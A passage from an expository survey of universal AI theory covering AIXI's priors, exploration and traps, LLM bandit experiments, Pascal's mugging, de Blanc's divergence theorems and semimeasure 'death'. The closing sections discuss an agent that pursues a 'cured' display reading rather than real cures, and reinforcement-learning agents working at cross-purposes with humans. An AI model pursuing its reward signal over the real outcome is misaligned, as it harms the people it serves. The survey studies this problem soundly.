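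One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is a, and the new measure gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where the reward is always 0 after a and always 1 after any other first action. The remaining 0.01 is divided among all environments in the old proportions. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. Other weights can bring the policy "do nothing" within any chosen margin of the top score.

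A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not distinguish it from other policies. Take any policy π, and suppose another policy gets more reward than π in some environment. Then the two policies choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment first produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever otherwise. In that environment π gets more reward, so the other policy does not do at least as well in every environment.

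### The search for a natural reference machine

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter themselves want to count the machines behind their results as unnatural. AIXI also still maximises expected reward under whatever prior it has. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it solves the problem of exploration implicitly, without a bonus for curiosity. It takes actions that are likely to reduce uncertainty in a useful way because they lead to higher expected rewards later, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough. But an agent with the dogmatic prior is 99% certain from the start, so it calculates that exploring would be a waste.

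To exclude such priors, the defence needs a criterion for which universal machines are natural, and nobody has found one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to give every machine a weight without any arbitrary choice. He considered a process that moves from one machine to another, with probabilities that depend on how long a compiler each needs to simulate the other. The weights would have come from the stationary distribution of this process, but it doesn't have one.

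Another proposal is to admit only machines with short interpreters both to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. A further objection is that any limit high enough to admit ordinary programming languages also admits the dogmatic machine. The interpreter in one direction is only 7 bits long, and the one in the other direction only has to describe π and ε in addition to the original machine. A policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

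Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This would replace an arbitrary prior with a learned one, and it should help with actions whose results somebody has recorded. Whether it helps with untried actions is less clear, and they also note that watching others act can be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

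Leike and Hutter proved that universality alone does not guarantee sensible behaviour, but not that a prior someone would actually choose is dogmatic. The milder failure, where an agent stops exploring too early, can happen without an unusual prior. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour in some computable environments.

### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting its beliefs before it has learned much, and then it never gathers the evidence that would correct them. The remedies make the agent explore more than its own expected reward would justify. They usually aim at asymptotic optimality, where the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value achievable from its current situation, in every environment of the class. The strong version requires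 this with probability one, while the weak version requires it only on average over time, so an agent may keep making bad mistakes if they take up an ever smaller share of its time.

In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and draws again. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred is an environment other than ν. The agent then follows the best policy for that environment, even if that means leaving π, and any reward it receives after leaving refutes ν. More generally, the true environment always keeps some posterior weight, so the agent draws it repeatedly. If a policy's value is higher in some other environment than in the true one, the agent will eventually draw that environment, try the policy and discover the error.

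In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. They also prove that its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best informed policy, grows more slowly than time if the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent can switch to the optimal policy at any point and still obtain most of the value. Neither result gives a rate. Thompson sampling also does not achieve strong optimality. In one of their examples, the agent takes the same detour infinitely often, losing reward each time, to check whether a path that has always been closed has opened.

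Exploration of this kind can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses the first arm every time and gets 10 less in total than if it had always chosen the best arm. In an example of this form, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues find that Thompson sampling tries half of the other arms on average before it finds the best one, which here would lose about 500. Exploring as little as the Bayes-optimal agent does is a mistake only when the agent's prior is wrong.

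BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore developed in his 2013 thesis, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. During a burst, the agent chooses actions for their expected information gain, which is how much it expects them to change its posterior. It starts a burst whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever the reference machine, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling tests only policies that might be optimal, while BayesExp explores the whole class of environments and so learns to predict the results of actions it would not take to maximise utility. To learn this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

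An agent called Inq has the strongest guarantee. It explores at random times, and is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. In 2019, it was still unknown whether any agent with an unbounded horizon could achieve this.

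Optimism is a simpler remedy. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis its data still allow. If the hypothesis is too favourable, the agent finds out by acting on it. Cohen and colleagues note that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments. Even simpler methods do worse. For example, an agent that takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about an effect it can observe only at exponentially growing intervals.

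### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. This matters if the environment contains traps, situations from which no later action can recover the lost utility. Inside a trap all actions are equally bad, so every action there counts as optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues warn that their guarantee therefore gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. They add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all of them, in case one leads to high utility.

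Cohen and colleagues turned this warning into a theorem. They assume that the true environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up so restricted that it no longer could, which they call incapacitation. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities may recur, but too rarely to make up a fixed share of the time.

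The proof begins with the lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent had tried some sequence of actions 50 times and would never try it again, although it kept having the opportunity. Consider a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the 51st try and then gives the maximum reward for ever. This environment would have produced the same history for the agent. But in it, an agent that never makes the 51st try stays far below the optimal value for ever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of tries. If each try of some sequence carries at least a one in a thousand risk of destruction, the probability of surviving 4,603 tries is below 1%, and it goes to zero as the tries continue.

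This imagined environment is like ν in the dogmatic prior, except that the untried action leads to paradise instead of hell. Both environments fit everything the agent has seen, and no on-policy data can count against either. An agent that gives hell enough weight never explores, while one that must perform well in every environment with a hidden paradise explores until something destroys or disables it. How much an agent should risk on an untried action therefore depends on its prior.

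Cohen and colleagues apply their result to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, where it holds even without the assumption about the maximum reward. Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that environments are ergodic, and Cohen and colleagues suspect this habit may have misdirected the design of safe exploration. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

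They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It maximises expected reward under its own posterior but sometimes lets the mentor act, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Both results require a bounded horizon and a prior that gives positive weight to the mentor's actual policy.

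Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The mentor's knowledge of the traps made the test favourable to Mentee. The guarantee covers only exploration, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting a mistaken belief. Other designs, described in a later section, avoid traps by being pessimistic about untried actions.

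### Exploration by language models

Pretraining leaves language models with expectations about which actions will be rewarded, although these are not an explicit Bayesian prior. Bandit problems are a simple test of whether models explore enough to correct these expectations. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a bandit whose arms give a reward of either 0 or 1, with 500 choices in each of 20 runs. At temperature 0, where the model always produces its most probable output, it never chose the best arm in the second half of 90% of the runs. Its average regret was 90, compared with 17.6 for UCB, a classical algorithm that favours arms it has rarely tried (a form of optimism). A plain greedy algorithm, which has no provision for exploring, had a regret of 48.5, so the model explored even less than that algorithm.

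Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, helped only at high settings. At temperature 1, regret was still 86.9. At 1.5 it fell to 34.6, but the model gave more invalid answers and did not consistently exploit the best arm. Gurjar and colleagues explain that temperature varies individual words, and different words often amount to the same action. Their method, which needs no further training, asks the model for several candidate actions at once, scores them by the probabilities the model assigns to their words, and samples among them, widely at first and more narrowly later. This reduced regret to 28.7, close to the 25.7 of Thompson sampling.

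In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) studied the influence of prior expectations more directly by changing only the names of the arms. In the condition shown here, the three arms always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once would have revealed the best. The names were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, the best arm was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". The table gives regret, averaged over 10 runs, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst), for prompts that openly described the task as a bandit problem.

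| Model | Helpful names | Random strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

UCB1, a standard version of UCB that sees only the rewards, had a regret of 0.15. Qwen and Gemini came very close to that with random strings as names, so they were able to explore. Misleading names stopped Qwen from exploring in most cases. When Austin and colleagues presented the task as recommending clothes, OLMo with misleading names had a regret of 1.00, which means it chose the worst arm almost every time. Misleading names affected Gemini less, but its regret in the clothing task rose to 0.56 when the names drew on general knowledge about clothes and weather. These are small or mid-sized models tested on toy problems with ten runs per condition. The differences between the three suggest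 that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

The models explored far more when Austin and colleagues lowered the average rewards by 100, making them all negative (−25, −50 and −75). They switched arms more often and relied much less on the arms' names. The differences between the arms stayed the same, so a learner that only compares rewards should have behaved as before. Austin and colleagues attribute the change to conventions in the training text about what a normal reward looks like. If they are right, a model that expected the arm named "Highest" to be good, and received a modest positive number from it, had little reason to look further.

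## Tiny probabilities, very large stakes and probability left unassigned

Total variation distance limits the error in expected utility only if utility is bounded. If utility is unbounded, hypotheses too improbable to affect any forecast can determine every choice, and a universal prior always contains such hypotheses. A universal prior also leaves some probability unassigned. An agent has to assign a utility to this missing probability, although a predictor can ignore it.

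### The tail of the prior

The tail is the set of hypotheses with the smallest weights, and δ is their total weight. If the other hypotheses together give the next observation probability p, and the tail gives it probability t, the full mixture gives it probability (1 − δ)p + δt. Since t is at least 0, including the tail raises the log loss by at most −ln(1 − δ), or about δ nats. It can also lower the loss, but by less than 100δ nats if p is at least 0.01. For a tail with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, either change is below 10⁻²⁸ nats.

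Utility has no such limit. Suppose an action saves 10⁴⁰ lives under one hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and kills one person under all the others. The expected number of lives saved is about eight billion, so an agent that counts every life equally takes the action, even though it is almost certain that the action will kill one person and save nobody.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. Here 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but a short program can compute it. A prior based on program length therefore lowers the probability of the threat for the complexity of the story, but hardly at all for the number of victims.

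Eliezer Yudkowsky later used smaller numbers in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If a mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives (a googol), the penalty on program length may be enough of a defence. A formal description of the mugger's world probably takes more than 332 bits, which gives it a weight below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the offer is worth less than one life in expectation. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, so if the mugger offers to save that many lives, the same defence would need a description about a googol bits long. A 10,000-bit description would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which removes only 3,010 of the googol zeros.

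The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue with much smaller numbers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, who values every extra day of happy life equally, without limit and without discounting. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the mugger having magic powers and keeping any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

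Yudkowsky objects that 10¹⁸ is too small to cause the problem he had in mind, since he would give a random person's claim to such powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Bostrom's Pascal loses because he commits to one probability for promises of any size, when he could have let it fall as the promise grew. Under a prior based on program length, the probability can't fall enough for numbers like a googolplex, because their descriptions are too short.

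Paying the mugger might save the people, but he could just as well kill them because he was paid. These possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly for the agent to ignore them. If paying changes the probability that a googolplex of people survive by 10⁻⁵⁰ in either direction, that difference outweighs everything else the agent cares about. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would calculate such differences and act on them, whereas a human would dismiss the mugger.

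### De Blanc's theorem

The problem does not require a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that an agent with a broad enough prior and an unbounded utility function cannot calculate an expected utility at all. The environment in Peter de Blanc's model is a function that returns an observation for every action, with both coded as natural numbers. The agent has tried a finite number of actions and knows their results. He makes three assumptions:

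- The hypothesis class contains every computable function that agrees with the results so far.
- Some computable function takes the number of a program and returns a positive lower bound on the weight of the hypothesis that this program computes. The weights themselves need not be computable.
- The absolute value of the utility function U is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

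The expected utility of an action k is the sum of w(f) · U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f. De Blanc proves that under these assumptions the sum does not converge for any action the agent has not yet tried. A bounded utility function always gives a finite sum, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

A prior based on program length meets the second assumption. Describing program number n takes at most about 2 · log₂ n bits plus a constant, so its hypothesis has a weight of at least a constant divided by n². These weights fall so slowly that exponentially growing utilities are enough to make the sum diverge. For each n, one can write a hypothesis under which the action has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and the terms then grow roughly like 2ⁿ/n². But the theorem also covers priors whose weights fall at any faster computable rate, and for these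 de Blanc needs utilities that grow faster than every computable function.

He gets them from a relative of the busy beaver numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on input k, leaving out programs that never halt. For every computable function F, B(n) exceeds F(n) for infinitely many n. If it did so for only finitely many n, adding a constant to F would give a computable function G that exceeds B everywhere. By the recursion theorem, some program outputs G(m), where m is the program's own number. That program is one of the first m, so B(m) would be at least G(m), a contradiction.

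De Blanc then turns each program that outputs a large number into a hypothesis. The hypothesis repeats the known results for the actions already tried, and for every other action it returns an observation whose utility is at least that number in absolute value. This translation is computable, so the lower bound on the new hypothesis's weight still falls at a computable rate. B exceeds the inverse of that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1 and the sum cannot converge.

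An attempted counterexample, discussed online, fails because it leaves out hypotheses that the first assumption requires. Let the utility of an observation be the number itself, let hypothesis i have a weight of 3/4ⁱ, and let it never output more than 2ⁱ. The expected utility of any action is then at most the sum of 3 · 2ⁱ/4ⁱ, which is 3, although the utility function is unbounded. The arithmetic is correct, but the list of hypotheses is too short. For every function on the list, de Blanc's class also contains all computable functions that match it on the actions tried so far and return completely different values elsewhere. Another participant wrote down such a function, and the proposer gave up the counterexample. To keep the sum finite in this way, the agent would have to give zero weight to hypotheses such as "the laws of physics hold on every day except one".

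The theorem of 2007 concerns a single action. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends it to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility function that depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations. No program can read an infinite sequence, so the adapted condition is that some program can establish lower bounds on a sequence's utility from a finite beginning of it, with no limit to how high these bounds can be. Under this condition, the expected utility of every policy after any finite history is either infinite or undefined. If the program can also establish arbitrarily low utilities, expected utility is always undefined. More data do not help, because for any finite history there are computable environments that fit it and then deliver arbitrarily high utility.

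De Blanc's result does not cover every unbounded utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence of observations is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded, but its expectation is finite because long programs have low weights. This utility function is uncomputable. De Blanc also leaves open what happens when utility depends on something other than observations.

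### Replies that change the utility function

De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution. If no outcome is worth more than 10¹⁵ happy days, Bostrom's mugger can offer at most 0.1 days in expectation, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But if the bound is 10¹⁷ days, the mugger can offer up to ten days in expectation, and Pascal accepts. Any bound also changes what the agent wants. Bostrom's Pascal considers 2,000 days twice as good as 1,000, but an agent with a bounded utility function cannot always value twice as many days twice as much. When its utility is close to the upper limit, it will hardly care whether another billion people live or die.

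A bounded utility function guarantees that expected utilities exist, but not that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment in which the agent can collect a reward once, and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever never collects it, so no policy is best. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which here means that the distant future matters less and less.

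Discounting has this effect, and it also limits total utility if the utility of each moment is limited. Suppose Pascal discounts by 1% per year and can enjoy at most one happy day per calendar day. An endless happy life is then worth about 36,500 happy days to him, and the mugger's promise is worth less than 10⁻¹¹ happy days in expectation. But discounting barely reduces the weight of a threat to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people tomorrow. It also doesn't avoid de Blanc's first theorem, which does not involve time. AIXI avoids the problem because it combines discounting with rewards between 0 and 1.

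### Replies that change the prior

An agent can keep its unbounded utility function and instead give less weight to hypotheses with large stakes. A commenter on the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* points out that most of the trouble comes from combining a utility function with probabilities for which its expected value does not exist. The commenter says that unbounded utility seems acceptable if extreme events are improbable enough.

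A prior can keep expected utility finite without excluding any computable hypothesis. Number the computable hypotheses f₁, f₂, … and the actions 1, 2, …, and let Mₙ be the largest absolute utility that fₙ yields for any of the first n actions. Give fₙ a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ/(1 + Mₙ). For any action k, the n-th term of the expected utility sum has absolute value at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ whenever n ≥ k, so the sum is finite. Every computable hypothesis has a positive weight, so this is a universal prior in Leike and Hutter's sense. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to it because its weights have no positive computable lower bound. Calculating such a bound from a program's number would require knowing how large the program's outputs are, even though some programs never halt.

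The drawback is that the agent's beliefs now depend on its utility function. If the true hypothesis involves stakes of M, the dominance bound on total excess log loss rises by ln(1 + M). Stakes of 10¹⁸ add about 41 nats, but stakes of a googolplex add about 2.3 · 10¹⁰⁰. The agent's predictions may suffer little, because hypotheses with smaller stakes can fit the same observations, but it may never come to believe that the stakes are large.

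The economist Robin Hanson proposed basing the penalty on the agent's position rather than on utility. In a world of X people, only a few can decide the fate of all the others. In *Pascal's Muggle*, an agent drawn at random has a probability of at most about 100/X of being one of those few. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If the agent combines it with a penalty for program length, the number of lives at stake cancels out of the expected utility, which then depends only on how good the mugger's evidence is.

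But the penalty can make an agent immune to evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who tears open the sky to demonstrate his powers. The agent then believes in the powers, but still doesn't believe that five dollars will save a googolplex of lives, because believing that would take about a googol bits of evidence. Long before it had that much evidence, the agent would find it more likely that its neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce what it sees. For the same reason, the agent would have to reject a simple physical theory that fits all the data if the theory implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

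With less extreme numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far decide whether it will. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Human eyes supply about a million bits per second. He finds the resulting state of mind unsatisfactory but knows no better prior than one with both penalties.

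In 2007, Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses for the time and memory they need, as the speed prior does for time. Simulating X people takes at least X steps, so the penalty would grow with the number of victims. He called this a hack and doubted it was true. The penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation. A penalty on time also doesn't solve de Blanc's problem. If utility is the number the agent observes, a program that prints 1 followed by t zeros in roughly t steps loses weight by a factor of about t, while the utility grows to 10ᵗ.

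### Correcting or ignoring small probabilities

Pascal could also distrust his own estimate. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal supposes that muggers come in two equally common types, with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰ of being honest, and that he can only guess which type he faces. The correct probability is about 5 · 10⁻¹⁷ whichever he guesses. Suppose a mugger makes an offer worth 1.5 wallets by Pascal's estimate. If Pascal guessed 10⁻¹⁶, the correct probability makes the offer worth only 0.75 wallets, and he should refuse. If he guessed 10⁻²⁰, the offer is worth more than 7,500 wallets, because the mugger promised far more to make up for the low estimate.

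Russell also considers errors that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These still inflate expected utilities, because a tenfold overestimate adds more than a tenfold underestimate takes away. In his example, the true probability is probably within two orders of magnitude of 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal's estimates are typically off by three orders of magnitude. Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, so he turns down an offer with an apparent hundredfold return but still accepts one with an apparent thousandfold return. He should multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500. The correction therefore makes him refuse offers from some muggers who look honest and accept offers from others who look especially dishonest. It changes only the agent's calculation of its posterior, not its prior or utility function, and a large enough promise still outweighs it.

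Another option is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests a principled reason for doing so, which is that very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but it describes the threshold as still somewhat arbitrary. The rule changes how the agent combines its beliefs and values, without changing the beliefs or values themselves.

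The rule also makes choices depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a plane has 1,000 parts that each have a one-in-two-million chance of causing a crash. If the agent considers the parts one at a time, it ignores every risk. If it considers a crash as a single event, the probability is about one in 2,000 and it takes the risk into account. With a universal prior, the threshold cannot apply to individual hypotheses, because a hypothesis of 20 bits has a weight below one in a million. Repetition causes another problem, since an agent that ignores a one-in-ten-million risk of death on each of ten million occasions has a 63% chance of dying.

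### Probability with no continuation

The hypotheses discussed so far give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to 1, but some hypotheses in a universal prior do not. A program can print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. Nobody can filter out all such programs, because that would require solving the halting problem. Solomonoff's mixture therefore contains semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is called the semimeasure loss.

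For a predictor, the shortfall is easy to remove. If the mixture gives the next symbol a probability of 0.6 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1, dividing both by their sum, 0.9, gives 0.667 and 0.333. This is called Solomonoff normalisation. It reduces the log loss by 0.105 nats whichever symbol comes next, so a predictor gains from it whenever there is a next symbol to predict. Wyeth and Hutter point out that there are other ways to redistribute the missing probability, none of which seems to be canonical.

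For an agent, however, removing the shortfall can reverse a choice. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Action 2 has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. The safe policy, which always chooses action 1, is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the risky policy, which always chooses action 2, the reward at step t arrives only if the interaction has survived t times, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. The risky policy is therefore worth the sum of 2 · 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ over all steps, which is 2/3.

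If the probabilities are renormalised, action 2 always gives a reward of 2, so the risky policy is worth 2. The renormalised probabilities predict the agent's observations perfectly, since any reward that follows action 2 is 2. But an agent that plans with them chooses the risky policy, and the interaction then lasts only one completed step on average.

### Death

The value is 2/3 if we interpret the end of the interaction as the agent's death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) justify this interpretation in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace the missing probability with a death state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0, and prove that every policy has the same value as under the original semimeasure. An agent that plans with semimeasures therefore values death at 0, although nobody has specified that number.

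Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually makes no difference to an agent's choices. Here it does, because the value of death stays at 0. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky one. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0. If rewards are always negative, the same agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

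They suggest this could serve as a safeguard, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, before it improved itself to a dangerous level. They admit that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

An agent that has to learn how dangerous its environment is faces another problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of death, and the agent starts with equal weights on this true hypothesis and on a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each time the agent survives, the safe hypothesis gains weight, because it gave survival a higher probability. Of 1,000 such agents, about 366 survive 100 steps, and each survivor has lowered the weight of the true hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.27, although the risk on the next step is still 1%.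 Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it takes, goes to zero whatever the true risk is. They call this an observation selection effect.

AIXI's estimate of the probability that an action will kill it goes to zero only if it takes the action and survives. If one action is perfectly safe and another is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps and can keep assigning a high probability to dying if it did.

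### Ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match an agent's chance of dying. A program that stops printing may instead be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. On this second reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations.

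To get a single value from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities. For a non-negative utility function, this is the integral, over all b from 0 upwards, of the probability that the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. It equals the usual expected value when the probabilities form an ordinary distribution, and the lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set when they form a semimeasure and the utility function is bounded.

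In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1, so in the worst case the agent receives 1 at every step from the point where the predictions stop. They stop at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the rewards from then on are worth 2 · 2⁻ᵗ. Multiplying these two and summing over all t adds 2/3 to the value under the death reading, for a total of 4/3. The safe policy has no missing probability, so it is always worth 1.

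| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of the risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, worst case | 4/3 | Risky |
| Renormalised away | 2 | Risky |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two values are equal whenever rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards in this example would therefore lower the worst-case value to 2/3 and make the agent switch to the safe policy, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

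The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a non-negative utility function from below, another program can do the same for its Choquet value in the universal mixture. Under the death reading, this is generally impossible when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst. The risky policy's credal set also contains a distribution under which every reward is 2, so the policy is worth 2 there, as it is after normalisation. They suggest one might instead look for a normalisation with a philosophical justification.

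## Hypotheses that no observation can tell apart

Two hypotheses may describe different worlds even if every observation has the same probability under both. The difference matters if utility depends on the state of the world.

Let ν and ρ be two such hypotheses, so that ν(x) = ρ(x) for every sequence of observations x, whatever the agent does. The data affect the ratio of their posterior weights only through ν(x)/ρ(x), which is always 1. Therefore

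w(ν | x) / w(ρ | x) = w(ν) / w(ρ),

and the posterior odds equal the prior odds for ever. Such hypotheses are observationally equivalent. An agent that has never tried some action could still try it and learn from the result, but no action yields evidence for ν over ρ.

Being unable to tell the two hypotheses apart does not make a predictor's forecasts worse. Together they contribute [w(ν) + w(ρ)] · ν(x) to the mixture, so moving weight from one to the other changes no forecast. If one of them is true, the predictor's total excess log loss is at most ln(1/(w(ν) + w(ρ))), which is a lower limit than the true hypothesis's weight alone would give.

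How an agent divides its weight between hypotheses that no observation can tell apart can affect what it chooses. Suppose a medical system can give patients a new treatment, after which a display always reads "cured". Under one hypothesis the treatment cures them, and under the other it only changes the display. A real cure has a utility of 1, a false one has a utility of 0, and an older treatment has a guaranteed utility of 0.6. If the system gives the real cure a weight of 0.7, the new treatment has an expected utility of 0.7 and the system chooses it. If the weight is 0.5, the expected utility is 0.5 and the system chooses the older treatment. With either weight, the system makes the same predictions about the display, and they are always correct.

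Over 1,000 patients, the first version loses 600 units of utility if the cure is false, and the second loses 400 if it is real. In either case, both versions have zero log loss, and the total variation distance between their forecasts of the display and the truth is also zero. But when the forecasts cover patients' health as well as the readings, the first version's distance from the truth is 0.3 if the cure is real and 0.7 if it is false, and it never shrinks. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't guarantee that this distance will shrink, because it covers only sequences of observations.

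Another instrument can break the equivalence. If a blood test could show in advance whether the treatment works, the system could use the new treatment if it does and the old one if it doesn't. This would raise expected utility from 0.7 to 0.88 for the first version and from 0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the test would be worth up to 0.18 and 0.20 to them. But perhaps the treatment falsifies the blood test as well. This third hypothesis survives a good test result and keeps its prior odds against a real cure. Under a prior based on program length, those odds will often be low, because the program has to specify the second deception too. If it needs ten bits more than the program for a real cure, the odds in favour of the real cure are 1,024 to 1. The system can then act with confidence, but its confidence in the real cure over this hypothesis comes entirely from the prior. (A universal prior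 also covers worlds in which other agents simulate everything the system observes, which a later section discusses.)

In Solomonoff's setting, a hypothesis is a distribution over observations, so a real cure and a false one that produce the same observations count as a single hypothesis with a single weight. To prefer real cures, an agent needs a prior over hypotheses that also describe what it does not observe.

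### Utility over observations and utility over the world

An agent can avoid the problem if its utility function depends only on observations, as AIXI's does. If the reading "cured" has a utility of 1, the new treatment is worth 1 under both hypotheses and their prior weights no longer matter. But the agent then pursues the reading rather than the cure. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that agents based on reinforcement learning will often work at cross-purposes with humans, because the agents maximise expected reward and humans have other goals.

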